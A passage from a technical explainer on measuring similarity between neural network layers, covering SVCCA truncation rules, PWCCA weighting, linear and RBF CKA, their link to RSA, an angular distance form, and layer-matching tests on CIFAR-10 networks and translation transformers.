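Truncation does change the score when we compare B with C. If their extra directions are unrelated, 50 of the 200 correlations are 1 and the rest are 0, so the mean is 0.25. Removing the noise from B leaves 50 directions, all of which C contains, and the score rises to 1. This assumes that the noise holds less than 1% of B's variance, because SVCCA separates noise from signal only by variance.

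A 2017 experiment supports the idea that a trained layer needs few of its directions. Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and used SVCCA to rank the directions of a fully connected layer with 512 neurons. When they restricted the layer's output to the top 25 directions, without retraining, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. These directions did not correspond to single neurons, and keeping even 100 well-chosen neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the top 20 directions. But the ranking also used agreement with the second network, so the result doesn't show that low variance alone identifies noise.

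Truncation also has a numerical benefit. Kornblith and colleagues point out that CCA is sensitive to small errors when some directions have far less variance than others. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0.001u₂, and rounding adds 0.001u₃. The error is negligible next to a neuron of size 10, but it rotates the weak neuron's direction by 45 degrees and lowers a perfect correlation to 0.71.

### The invariance becomes conditional

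SVCCA still ignores rotations and isotropic scaling, because neither changes each principal component's share of the variance, so truncation keeps the same components. Stretching some directions more than others can change which components truncation keeps. Kornblith and colleagues therefore list SVCCA as invariant to invertible linear transformations only if truncation keeps the same subspace. The abstract of the 2017 paper describes SVCCA as invariant to affine transformations (linear transformations plus a constant shift), but this is true only of the CCA step.

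In the example, the first principal component of each layer holds 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps only that direction. It keeps u₁ for X and Y, u₃ for Z and u₂ for W. Its scores with X are therefore 1 for Y and 0 for Z and W. X and W differ only in the scale of one neuron, which CCA ignores, so CCA gives them a perfect score. SVCCA gives them 0 because the rescaling changes which direction it keeps.

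The cut-off can also make the score jump. Multiplying neuron 2 of X by 1.01 lowers the first component's share of the variance to 98.99%, just under the threshold, so SVCCA now keeps both directions of X. It still keeps only u₂ from W, and because u₂ is now among the directions kept from X, the score between X and W goes from 0 to 1. In a layer with hundreds of retained directions, gaining or losing one would change the mean only a little.

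Batch normalisation, a common operation, is a real example. It rescales each neuron by its variance over a batch of inputs, then applies a learned scale and shift. Once its settings are fixed, it only scales each neuron and adds a constant, so CCA should give a perfect score between a layer and its normalised copy. Raghu and colleagues found nearly perfect SVCCA scores and attributed the slight reduction to a change in the directions that hold 99% of the variance. The page for their code, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes the normalised layers as "representationally identical" to the preceding ones, which fits CCA better than SVCCA.

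### Two versions of the 99% rule

The 2017 paper gives two truncation rules. In the main text, SVCCA keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. In the appendix, it keeps enough for the sum of their singular values to reach 99% of the total. The variance along a principal component is proportional to the square of its singular value, so the two rules can keep very different numbers of directions.

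X, Y, Z and W each have singular values of 10 and 1. The first accounts for 100/101 of the variance but only 10/11 (90.9%) of the sum of singular values. So under the appendix's rule, SVCCA discards nothing, and the scores return to the CCA values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

The gap can be just as large in a wide layer. Suppose a layer has 512 directions whose singular values fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The variance rule keeps 54 of them, and the singular-value rule keeps 479.

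Both versions of the rule are in use. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) keeps the components that explain 99% of the variance, and *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) also states the rule in terms of variance. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) sums unsquared singular values but calls the result variance. The *Introduction* on notebook.community, a copy of the SVCCA authors' tutorial, does the same in its code, dividing one sum of singular values by another to get the "fraction of variance explained." Two SVCCA scores "at 99%" are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same rule.

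### Weighting directions instead of discarding them

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed a method without a cut-off. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the canonical correlations but gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activations. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical direction in X, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the column for neuron j. The weight and the score are

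αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ| and PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ.

For X and Y, the shared direction u₁ has a weight of 10 and the unshared u₂ has a weight of 1, so the score is 10/11. For X and Z, the weights are the same but the shared direction is u₂, so the score is 1/11. PWCCA separates Y from Z without discarding any directions. X and W still score 1, because all their canonical correlations are 1 and the weights don't change the average.

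| Score with X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |

The weights come from only one of the two layers, so PWCCA is not symmetric. Y and W share u₁, which is the dominant direction in Y but a minor one in W. Their score is 10/11, or 0.91, with weights from Y and 10/110, or 0.09, with weights from W. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged the asymmetry in a footnote. According to *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), the original code takes the weights from the layer with fewer dimensions, but this convention does not determine which layer to use when both have the same width.

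Unlike plain CCA, PWCCA is also sensitive to rotations of the layer that supplies the weights, because a sum of absolute values depends on the choice of axes. Take a layer with the neurons 5u₁ + 3u₂ and 4u₂, and compare it with Y, which contains u₁ but not u₂. The weight of u₁ is 5 and that of u₂ is 3 + 4 = 7, so the score is 5/12, or 0.42. A rotation, which preserves all distances between inputs, can turn the two neurons into 3u₁ + 5u₂ and −4u₁. The weights are then 7 and 5, and the score is 7/12, or 0.58.

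Reordering the neurons doesn't change PWCCA, at least when no two canonical correlations are equal, because it only reorders the terms of each sum in the formula. Klabunde and colleagues nevertheless list PWCCA as sensitive even to neuron order. PWCCA takes its weights from one of the two layers, and it also ignores every invertible linear transformation of the other.

Squaring both the dot products in the weights and the correlations removes PWCCA's dependence on axes. Kornblith and colleagues showed that PWCCA then becomes the share of X's variance that a linear regression on the other layer can predict. In the rotation example, both squared weights are 25 before and after the rotation, so the score stays at 0.5.

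The choice of method also affects results on real layers. The SVCCA tutorial uses 10,000 test images to compare the 500-neuron second hidden layers of two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The mean canonical correlation is 0.41. SVCCA with 20 directions gives 0.73 and PWCCA gives 0.72. Averaging only the 20 highest CCA correlations gives 0.96, though this measure also scores much higher by chance than the others. The tutorial describes SVCCA and PWCCA as heuristics and warns that small directions may be meaningful in some networks, such as those with saturating neurons. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* notes that researchers have not agreed on a preferred variant, and adopts PWCCA because it has no threshold to set.

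### Turning a convolutional layer into a table

Convolutional layers, common in image networks, require an extra decision before any of these methods can be applied. Each channel in such a layer applies one small filter at every position in the image, so for each input the layer produces a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels, rather than a single row.

A second tutorial by the SVCCA authors, available as notebook.community's *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, uses 1,000 test images and a layer with 64 channels at 16 by 16 positions. There are at least three ways to make a table from it:

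| Method | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Treat each position as another input | 256,000 | 64 |
| Treat each position in each channel as a neuron | 1,000 | 16,384 |
| Average each channel over all positions | 1,000 | 64 |

Theorem 1 applies to the second table. If the activations have the highest possible rank, CCA gives a perfect score between this layer and any other layer of that rank, so the score doesn't measure how similar they are. The first and third tables have far more rows than columns, so they don't have this problem.

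An invertible linear transformation can mix channels in the first table, but only in the same way at every position. In the second table, it can also mix positions, so rearranging them does not affect the score. Averaging removes the information about position before the comparison.

Raghu and colleagues recommended the first method for comparing two versions of the same layer, where each position corresponds to the same image patch in both. They recommended the second for different layers, whose positions may not correspond. When the layers have different heights and widths, the tutorial suggests either averaging over positions or interpolating the smaller layer to match the larger.

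The second method takes a lot of computation, so Raghu and colleagues first applied a discrete Fourier transform to each channel. This transform is a complex-valued counterpart of a rotation, so it doesn't change the CCA result. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image and the convolutions wrap around at the edges, different frequencies are uncorrelated. For the tutorial's layer, the 16,384 by 16,384 covariance matrix then breaks into 256 blocks of 64 by 64. Ordinary image sets don't contain every shifted copy, but Raghu and colleagues found that the covariances were still close to this pattern.

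Even a single paper may compute different scores from different tables. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) treated positions or tokens as separate inputs for PWCCA, but flattened each input's activations into a single row for linear CKA. A disagreement between the two scores could then come from the different tables rather than from the scores' different invariances.

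### What SVCCA and PWCCA found

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA mainly to study how networks learn. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network (one with skip connections) on CIFAR-10, then compared each layer at many points during training with the layers of the finished network. The layers near the input generally reached their final representations first, so the researchers proposed freeze training, in which the lower layers stop updating one after another. Freezing layers this way saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images.

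They also found that two convolutional networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds, had similar first and last layers but less similar middle ones, and that a convolutional and a residual network were most similar in their lower layers. In a residual network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the score between a layer and the network's output for fire trucks rose at earlier layers than the scores for four dog breeds. They compressed each of five upper layers of a small network to 35% of its size, with hardly any loss of accuracy, by keeping only the leading SVCCA directions.

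Morcos and colleagues began their related case for PWCCA by comparing layers during training with their final versions, and found that many canonical correlations kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had stabilised most by the middle of training remained stable afterwards, while the 100 least stable kept drifting. They took the drifting directions to be noise that an unweighted mean should not count. They also tested the measures on artificial data that mixed shared signals with weak, unrelated noise across 200 neurons. As the share of noise directions grew, the unweighted mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA remained largely stable.

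They then compared networks that generalise with networks that memorise. Five networks learned CIFAR-10 with its true labels, and five learned the same images with one fixed set of shuffled labels. All ten fitted their training data almost perfectly. In the early layers, networks were about equally similar within each group. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more alike than those trained on shuffled labels, which resembled one another no more than they resembled the true-label networks.

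Euclidean and cosine distances did not show this difference. Morcos and colleagues concluded that each network had learned a different linear transformation of a similar solution. But those distances can change when neurons are simply reordered, so their failure doesn't show that a score must ignore every invertible linear transformation. A score that ignores only rotations might have shown the same difference.

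Wider networks were also more similar to one another than narrow ones. Across these networks, the correlation between PWCCA distance (1 minus the score) and test accuracy was −0.96, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that similarity between seeds might predict accuracy without test data. However, the wider networks were also more accurate, so the correlation could reflect width alone. In a separate set of 200 networks with the same design but different seeds and learning rates, PWCCA revealed five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rates. Earlier work that measured how well each network tolerated the removal of its channels had found nearly the same clusters.

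Morcos and colleagues also found that lower layers settle first in recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. Euclidean and cosine distances showed the same order less clearly, so the finding does not depend on ignoring linear transformations. But it depends partly on how the canonical correlations are averaged, because the result for a deeper recurrent network changed noticeably when they used the unweighted mean.

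All of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes SVCCA as largely superseded by CKA for comparing networks trained from different seeds, because CKA identifies corresponding layers more reliably. SVCCA is still used, sometimes in altered form. *Looking Inside LLMs* replaces the mean correlation with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations, ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which grow without limit as ρ approaches 1. The sum can exceed 1 and tends to rise with the number of directions kept, so it is not comparable with an ordinary SVCCA score.

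## Linear CKA

Linear CKA compares the two layers' Gram matrices, which hold the dot products between a layer's activations for every pair of inputs. Unlike SVCCA, it has no cut-off to set and doesn't search for matching directions. Directions with little variance stay in the calculation but get very little weight.

### Comparing two tables of dot products

In the example with four pictures, the row of each Gram matrix for the dog indoors is:

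| Layer | Dog indoors | Dog outdoors | Cat indoors | Cat outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25.25 | 24.75 | −24.75 | −25.25 |
| Y | 25.25 | 24.75 | −25.25 | −24.75 |
| Z | 25.25 | −25.25 | −24.75 | 24.75 |
| W | 2,525 | −2,475 | 2,475 | −2,525 |

Linear CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two layers' Gram matrices and adds up the products. For X and Y, the row above contributes 2,500, as does each of the other three rows, so the total is 10,000. For X and Z, the positive and negative products almost cancel, and the total is 1. The total is the inner product of the two Gram matrices, which for X and Y is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

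A second way to compute it uses neurons instead of inputs. The trace of a product doesn't change when its last factor moves to the front, so

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one neuron's column in Y with one neuron's column in X. Comparing all pairs of inputs therefore gives the same number as comparing all pairs of neurons. For X and Y, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 100, and its square is again 10,000. The identity also saves work. With 10,000 inputs and layers of 512 and 768 neurons, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has 393,216.

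Dividing the inner product by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. Its general form is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

K and L are matrices of similarities between inputs, one for each layer, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n centres them (1 is a column of ones). When K and L are Gram matrices, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the other.

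HSIC depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation in X multiplies it by four, although the layer's geometry has the same shape as before. Kornblith and colleagues therefore used a normalised version:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y)/√(HSIC(X, X) HSIC(Y, Y)) = ‖YᵀX‖²/(‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, treated as lists of n² numbers. It lies between 0 and 1, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and the numerator of this one is a sum of squares. It is 0 only if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

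The score for X and Y is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. For X and Z it is 1/10,001, or 0.0001. For X and W the inner product is 20,000, but W's Gram matrix is so large that the score is only 0.02.

### Which changes leave the score the same

An orthogonal transformation doesn't change linear CKA, because the score is computed from Gram matrices alone and the transformation leaves them unchanged. Isotropic scaling doesn't change the score either, because multiplying X by α and Y by β multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by α²β².

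Linear CKA ignores constants added to the neurons' activations because centring removes them. If c lists the constant for each neuron, adding them turns X into X + 1cᵀ. Since H1 = 0, H(X + 1cᵀ) = HX.

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, showed why centring matters. They wanted to predict how well a table of similarities would serve a classifier by comparing it with a table built from the correct labels. In their example, all points in one class lie at −1 and all points in the other lie at 1, so the classes are perfectly separable. They then added 1 to every dot product, which has the same effect as adding a neuron whose activation is always 1. With classes of equal size, the uncentred score fell to 0.71, while the centred score was 1 for any class sizes. For a set of similarity tables on a real DNA dataset, the correlation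 with accuracy was 0.95 for centred scores and −0.45 for uncentred scores.

The only linear changes and shifts that linear CKA always ignores are orthogonal transformations, isotropic scaling and added constants. Linear CKA is the cosine between the entries of two Gram matrices, so it equals 1 only if the matrices are proportional, meaning XXᵀ = cYYᵀ for some positive c. In that case, X and Y differ only by an orthogonal transformation and a scaling, after the narrower table is padded with columns of zeros to match the wider one.

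Rescaling one neuron generally changes the score. If we multiply neuron 2 of X by t, the score between the original and the changed layer is

(10,000 + t²)/√(10,001 × (10,000 + t⁴)).

| t | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9996 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 |

The score barely changes until neuron 2 is almost as strong as neuron 1, and then it drops quickly. Setting t to 0, which deletes the neuron, gives a score of 0.99995. So rescaling a single neuron changes linear CKA noticeably only if the neuron holds a large share of the variance before or after the change.

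This sensitivity revealed a pattern in translation transformers that Kornblith and colleagues trained for their 2019 paper. Each block normalises its input and then multiplies every neuron by a learned scale. After the scaling, linear CKA was higher between two attention blocks, or between two feed-forward blocks, than between blocks of different kinds. The pattern recurred across seeds, but CCA could not detect it because the scaling does not change CCA scores.

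### CCA weighted by variance

The Gram matrix of X can be written in terms of its principal components:

XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ.

Here aᵢ lists the inputs' positions along the i-th component, scaled to length 1, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is n − 1 times the variance along it. Let bⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. The inner product of aᵢaᵢᵀ and bⱼbⱼᵀ is (aᵢ · bⱼ)², the squared correlation between the two components, so

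CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(aᵢ · bⱼ)²/(√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²).

The mean squared canonical correlation has a similar formula, where p₁ is the width of the narrower layer:

Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²/p₁.

Both formulas add up squared correlations between the same pairs of components. CCA counts every pair equally, while linear CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the variance the first component explains in X and the variance the second explains in Y, so Kornblith and colleagues describe it as resembling a weighted CCA. They point out that SVCCA and PWCCA also try to give low-variance directions less influence, but linear CKA treats the two layers symmetrically and requires no matrix decomposition.

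Linear CKA's weighting is steep because it multiplies a variance from each layer. In X, direction u₁ has ten times the standard deviation of u₂, and so 100 times its variance. PWCCA weights the two directions 10 to 1, and a linear regression that predicts X from the other layer weights them 100 to 1. If the other layer has the same spread, linear CKA weights them 10,000 to 1.

| Score with X | Y | Z | W |
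|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Share of X's variance predicted | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this example linear CKA comes closest to SVCCA, but it has no threshold at which the score could jump.

Real layers have many more directions. To see which of them two networks share, Kornblith and colleagues took two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and multiplied the components of one network by the Gram matrix of the other. If the two Gram matrices were equal, each component would keep its direction and be scaled by its eigenvalue. This nearly held for the largest components, but not for the smaller ones. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number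 of classes. A high linear CKA between such layers is therefore mostly evidence that they share a few dominant directions.

### From linear CKA to CCA

Linear CKA becomes a form of CCA if we remove the differences in variance first. Whitening replaces X with an orthonormal basis Q_X and Y with Q_Y, so every direction has the same variance. If X has p₁ independent neurons and Y has p₂, with p₁ no larger than p₂, then ‖Q_XᵀQ_X‖ is the size of an identity matrix, √p₁, and ‖Q_YᵀQ_Y‖ is √p₂. Therefore

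CKA(Q_X, Q_Y) = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²/√(p₁p₂) = R² √(p₁/p₂),

where R² is the mean squared canonical correlation. For layers of equal width the two scores are the same. For layers of 512 and 768 neurons, the whitened score can't exceed 0.82, even if the wider layer contains every direction of the narrower one. Whitening also brings back the invariance to all invertible linear transformations, and with it CCA's failure on layers with as many neurons as inputs.

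*The Confidence Score* (Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt, 2026) gives an example of how much the width factor can lower CKA. It compares two tables of similarities for eight inputs in two classes of four. In the first table, all members of a class are alike. In the second, each class is split into two pairs, and inputs are alike within a pair but unrelated across pairs. A classifier can label every input correctly from either table, but the CKA between them is 0.577. After centring, the first table has one direction and the second has three of equal variance, including that one. The canonical correlation is therefore 1, and the width factor is √(1/3), or 0.577. With more inputs, and so more pairs, the score approaches 0. Linear CKA is thus lower when one layer has variance that the other lacks, even if it also contains everything in the other layer.

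Partial whitening gives scores between CCA and linear CKA. Canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA from 1976, adds a positive constant κ to the variances that CCA divides by. The effect is to replace each eigenvalue λ with λ/(λ + κ). With κ = 0, every eigenvalue becomes 1 and the layer is fully whitened. When κ is much larger than all the eigenvalues, the new values are almost proportional to the old ones, and normalising them as in linear CKA gives ordinary linear CKA. The constant sets how large a direction has to be before it counts fully:

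| κ | X and Y | X and Z | X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| no limit | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Kornblith and colleagues derived this connection but did not recommend the intermediate scores for exploring networks, because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and the result depends on the number of inputs. They also thought regularisation would make it less clear what "similarity" meant. That seems right for a single reported score, but computing the score for several values of κ, as in the table, would show whether two layers agree in their large directions, their small ones or both.

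Williams and colleagues described another family of regularised scores that starts at CCA but ends at a different rotation-invariant measure. That measure is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖, whereas linear CKA uses the sum of their squares. For X and W it gives 0.20, ten times the linear CKA score, although both measures ignore rotations and isotropic scaling. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* reports that the two measures can differ two- to three-fold when comparing networks. Knowing what a score ignores is therefore not enough to interpret a value such as 0.6.

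### Which score suits which question

Suppose we want to know which pictures a layer treats as similar. The indoor dog's nearest neighbour is the other dog in X and Y, but a cat in Z and W. For this question, Y should therefore score as more similar to X than Z and W do. Linear CKA gives Y a much higher score than Z and W, but CCA does not.

Linear CKA is misleading about what a linear classifier could learn from each layer. Y scores 0.9999 with X, but no linear classifier can sort all four pictures into indoors and outdoors from Y. The two indoor pictures are at (5, 0.5) and (−5, −0.5) and the two outdoor ones are at (5, −0.5) and (−5, 0.5), so each pair is at opposite corners of a rectangle and no straight line separates the pairs. W scores only 0.02 with X, although a linear classifier can get the same information from W as from X. The CCA values, 0.5 for Y and 1 for W, are a better guide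 unless training will continue by gradient descent, when the difference in scale between X and W also matters.

The two scores are also useful together, provided the inputs far outnumber the neurons. A high CCA with a low linear CKA, as for X and W, suggests that the layers contain much the same directions at different scales. A linear CKA near 1 with a much lower CCA suggests that they share their large directions but differ in the small ones. Neither score shows whether those small directions are noise.

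### Older names and other kernels

Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which Yves Escoufier introduced in the early 1970s, long before it was used on neural networks. Robert and Escoufier (1976), in *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, presented it as a measure of how similar two configurations of the same n points are, even if the configurations have different numbers of dimensions. Comparing layers of different widths is the same problem. A later survey, *Measuring multivariate association*, covers significance tests for the RV coefficient, including permutation tests, which compare the observed value with values obtained after shuffling the points in one configuration.

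Kornblith and colleagues also identify linear CKA with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which psychologists used to compare the results of factor analyses. The coefficient is the cosine between two lists of numbers, computed without subtracting their means. Applying it to the entries of two centred Gram matrices gives linear CKA.

The word "kernel" refers to the function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Linear CKA uses the dot product. A common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

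k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. RBF CKA puts these values into the general HSIC formula and normalises as before. Because the kernel depends only on distances, the score ignores rotations and added constants.

CKA with an RBF kernel ignores isotropic scaling only if the kernel's bandwidth, σ, scales with the activations. If σ is fixed, doubling the activations doubles the distances between them and changes the kernel values. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between the activations for different inputs in each layer, so σ doubles too and the kernel values stay the same.

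RBF CKA can detect relationships that linear CKA misses. In one example, the first layer has two neurons, u₁ and u₂, and the second has one, u₃. For every picture, u₃ is twice the product of u₁ and u₂, so the first layer fully determines the second. But neither u₁ nor u₂ correlates with u₃, so linear CKA is 0. RBF CKA is 0.54 when σ is 0.4 times the median distance.

The bandwidth σ can also change the result. For X and W, RBF CKA is 0.03 when σ is 0.4 times the median distance, close to the linear score, but 0.97 when σ is 0.05 times the median. A kernel this narrow makes each picture similar to little except itself in both layers, and that alone makes the two tables of similarities look alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that RBF and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used linear CKA by default.

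### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of similarities for years before machine learning researchers began using linear CKA. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. In RSA, researchers record responses to a set of stimuli, compute the distance between each pair of responses, and compare the resulting table with one from another brain area, animal or model.

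Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that one common version of RSA differs from linear CKA only in a centring step. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

dᵢⱼ = kᵢᵢ + kⱼⱼ − 2kᵢⱼ,

where kᵢⱼ is their dot product. The first term is the same all along a row of the table, and the second is the same all down a column. Subtracting row and column means removes both, which leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor of −2 cancels when we take the cosine between two such tables, and the result is linear CKA.

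Without the centring, the scores are higher. All distances are positive or zero, so the cosine between two tables of distances tends to be high even if the layers have little in common. For X and Z, the cosine between the uncentred tables of squared distances is 0.505, while the linear CKA is 0.0001. Williams found that for three points in a plane, the uncentred score can't fall below 1/3. He considers this inflation arguably undesirable, but leaves open whether RSA should always include centring.

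The equivalence doesn't cover every form of RSA. The 2008 version used Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances. Williams excluded such versions because they are hard to analyse mathematically. Rank-based versions also ignore more than linear CKA does, since any change that preserves the order of the distances leaves the score unchanged.

### Turning the score into a distance

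Although 1 − CKA is 0 for equivalent layers, it isn't a true distance because it violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Suppose one layer has the single neuron u₁, another has the single neuron u₂, and a third has both. The first two layers have a CKA of 0, so 1 − CKA puts them 1 apart. Each has a CKA of 1/√2 with the third layer, so each is about 0.29 from it. The detour through the third layer is therefore about 0.59 long, which is shorter than the direct route of 1.

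Williams and colleagues solve this by taking the arccosine, which turns the score back into an angle. In the same example, the first two layers are 90 degrees apart and each is 45 degrees from the third, so the distance through the third layer equals the direct distance.

The inequality holds for any three layers. Scale their centred Gram matrices to length 1 and call them A, B and C. Let θ be the angle between A and B, and φ the angle between B and C. We can write

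A = B cos θ + U sin θ and C = B cos φ + V sin φ,

where U and V have length 1 and are at right angles to B. The inner product of A and C is then

cos θ cos φ + ⟨U, V⟩ sin θ sin φ.

Since ⟨U, V⟩ is at least −1, this is no smaller than cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ, which equals cos(θ + φ). A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so the angle between A and C is at most θ + φ.

The triangle inequality matters for methods that use many pairwise distances, such as clustering layers or drawing them on a map. If X is close to Y and Y is close to Z, these methods generally assume that X can't be far from Z. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, used the angle, which they call Angular CKA, to plot the layers of image classifiers as points on a sphere. They could then draw the shortest route from the input pixels to the correct labels and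 measure how far along it each layer had moved. They warn that satisfying the triangle inequality isn't enough for this. A measure that is 0 for equivalent layers and 1 for all others also satisfies it, but doesn't distinguish small differences from large ones.

Software packages don't all compute CKA the same way. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined code from five research projects and distinguished 12 variants. The variants differed in the kernel, in whether they returned the score or the angle, and in the formula for estimating HSIC, which affects the score's bias when there are few inputs. They gave widely different values for the same pair of datasets. Taking the cosine of an angle recovers the score, but Cloos and colleagues found that no simple rescaling reconciled the variants in general.

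## Finding the matching layer across seeds and architectures

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds. They assumed that each layer in one network should be most similar to the same layer in the other, so the fourth layer should match the fourth. They called this a sanity check, and linear CKA's success on it is a major reason CKA became the usual choice.

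### Ten networks of one design

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. Each network has ten layers, but they left the last out of the comparison because it produces the outputs for the ten classes. For each remaining layer of every network, they found the highest-scoring layer in each of the other nine networks and counted how often it was at the same position. This gives 10 × 9 × 9 = 810 matches, and a random guess among the nine candidate layers is right 11.1% of the time.

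| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 times the median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 times the median distance | 99.1% |

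Linear CKA missed about six of the 810. SVCCA and PWCCA did little or no better than guessing, and other truncation thresholds for SVCCA did not reveal the layer structure. The mean canonical correlation did far worse than guessing, so it must have been systematically higher for the wrong layers.

### Why CCA chose the wrong layers

The scores differ in accuracy partly because they weight low-variance directions differently. CCA counts these directions as much as high-variance ones, linear regression weights directions by their variance in one layer, and linear CKA weights them by their variance in both. Accuracy at finding the matching layer is 10.6% for CCA, 45.4% for linear regression and 99.3% for linear CKA.

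We would expect this if networks from different seeds mainly share their large directions, as these did in their 64-neuron pooling layer, where they shared only about ten dimensions. An unweighted average then mostly reflects directions the two networks don't share. SVCCA removes the smallest directions but weights the rest equally, which may be why changing its threshold didn't help.

Normalisation matters too. Without it, as in linear HSIC, a layer with large activations can score highly against almost anything.

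Another likely cause is that the layers differ greatly in width. If we count each position in each channel as a neuron, the first two layers have 16,384 neurons each and the pooling layer has 64. For two unrelated layers, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is the width of the wider one divided by n − 1. With the 50,000 training images used here, a layer of 16,384 neurons scores about 0.33 by chance against any narrower layer, while one of 2,304 neurons scores about 0.05. This difference can make narrow layers match wide ones instead of their counterparts.

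Both problems appear in the example with four pictures. Let X be a layer in one network, Y its counterpart in a second network, and Z another layer of that second network. Y and Z both have a CCA score of 0.5 with X, so CCA doesn't determine which one matches X. If Z gains a third neuron with the tiny activations 0.001u₁, its score rises to 1 and CCA selects the wrong layer. Linear CKA still gives 0.9999 for Y and 0.0001 for Z.

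### The same test on transformers

Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, and got very different results, which people quote less often. They compared the 12 sublayers of each network's encoder, so a random guess is right 8.3% of the time. The sublayers alternate between attention and feed-forward networks. Each one normalises its input, multiplies every neuron by a learned scale, applies its attention or feed-forward network, and adds the result to the residual stream. The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) for activations taken after each of these four steps.

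| Score | Normalisation | Scaling | Attention or feed-forward | Addition to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 times the median distance | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
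| SVCCA, mean correlation | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

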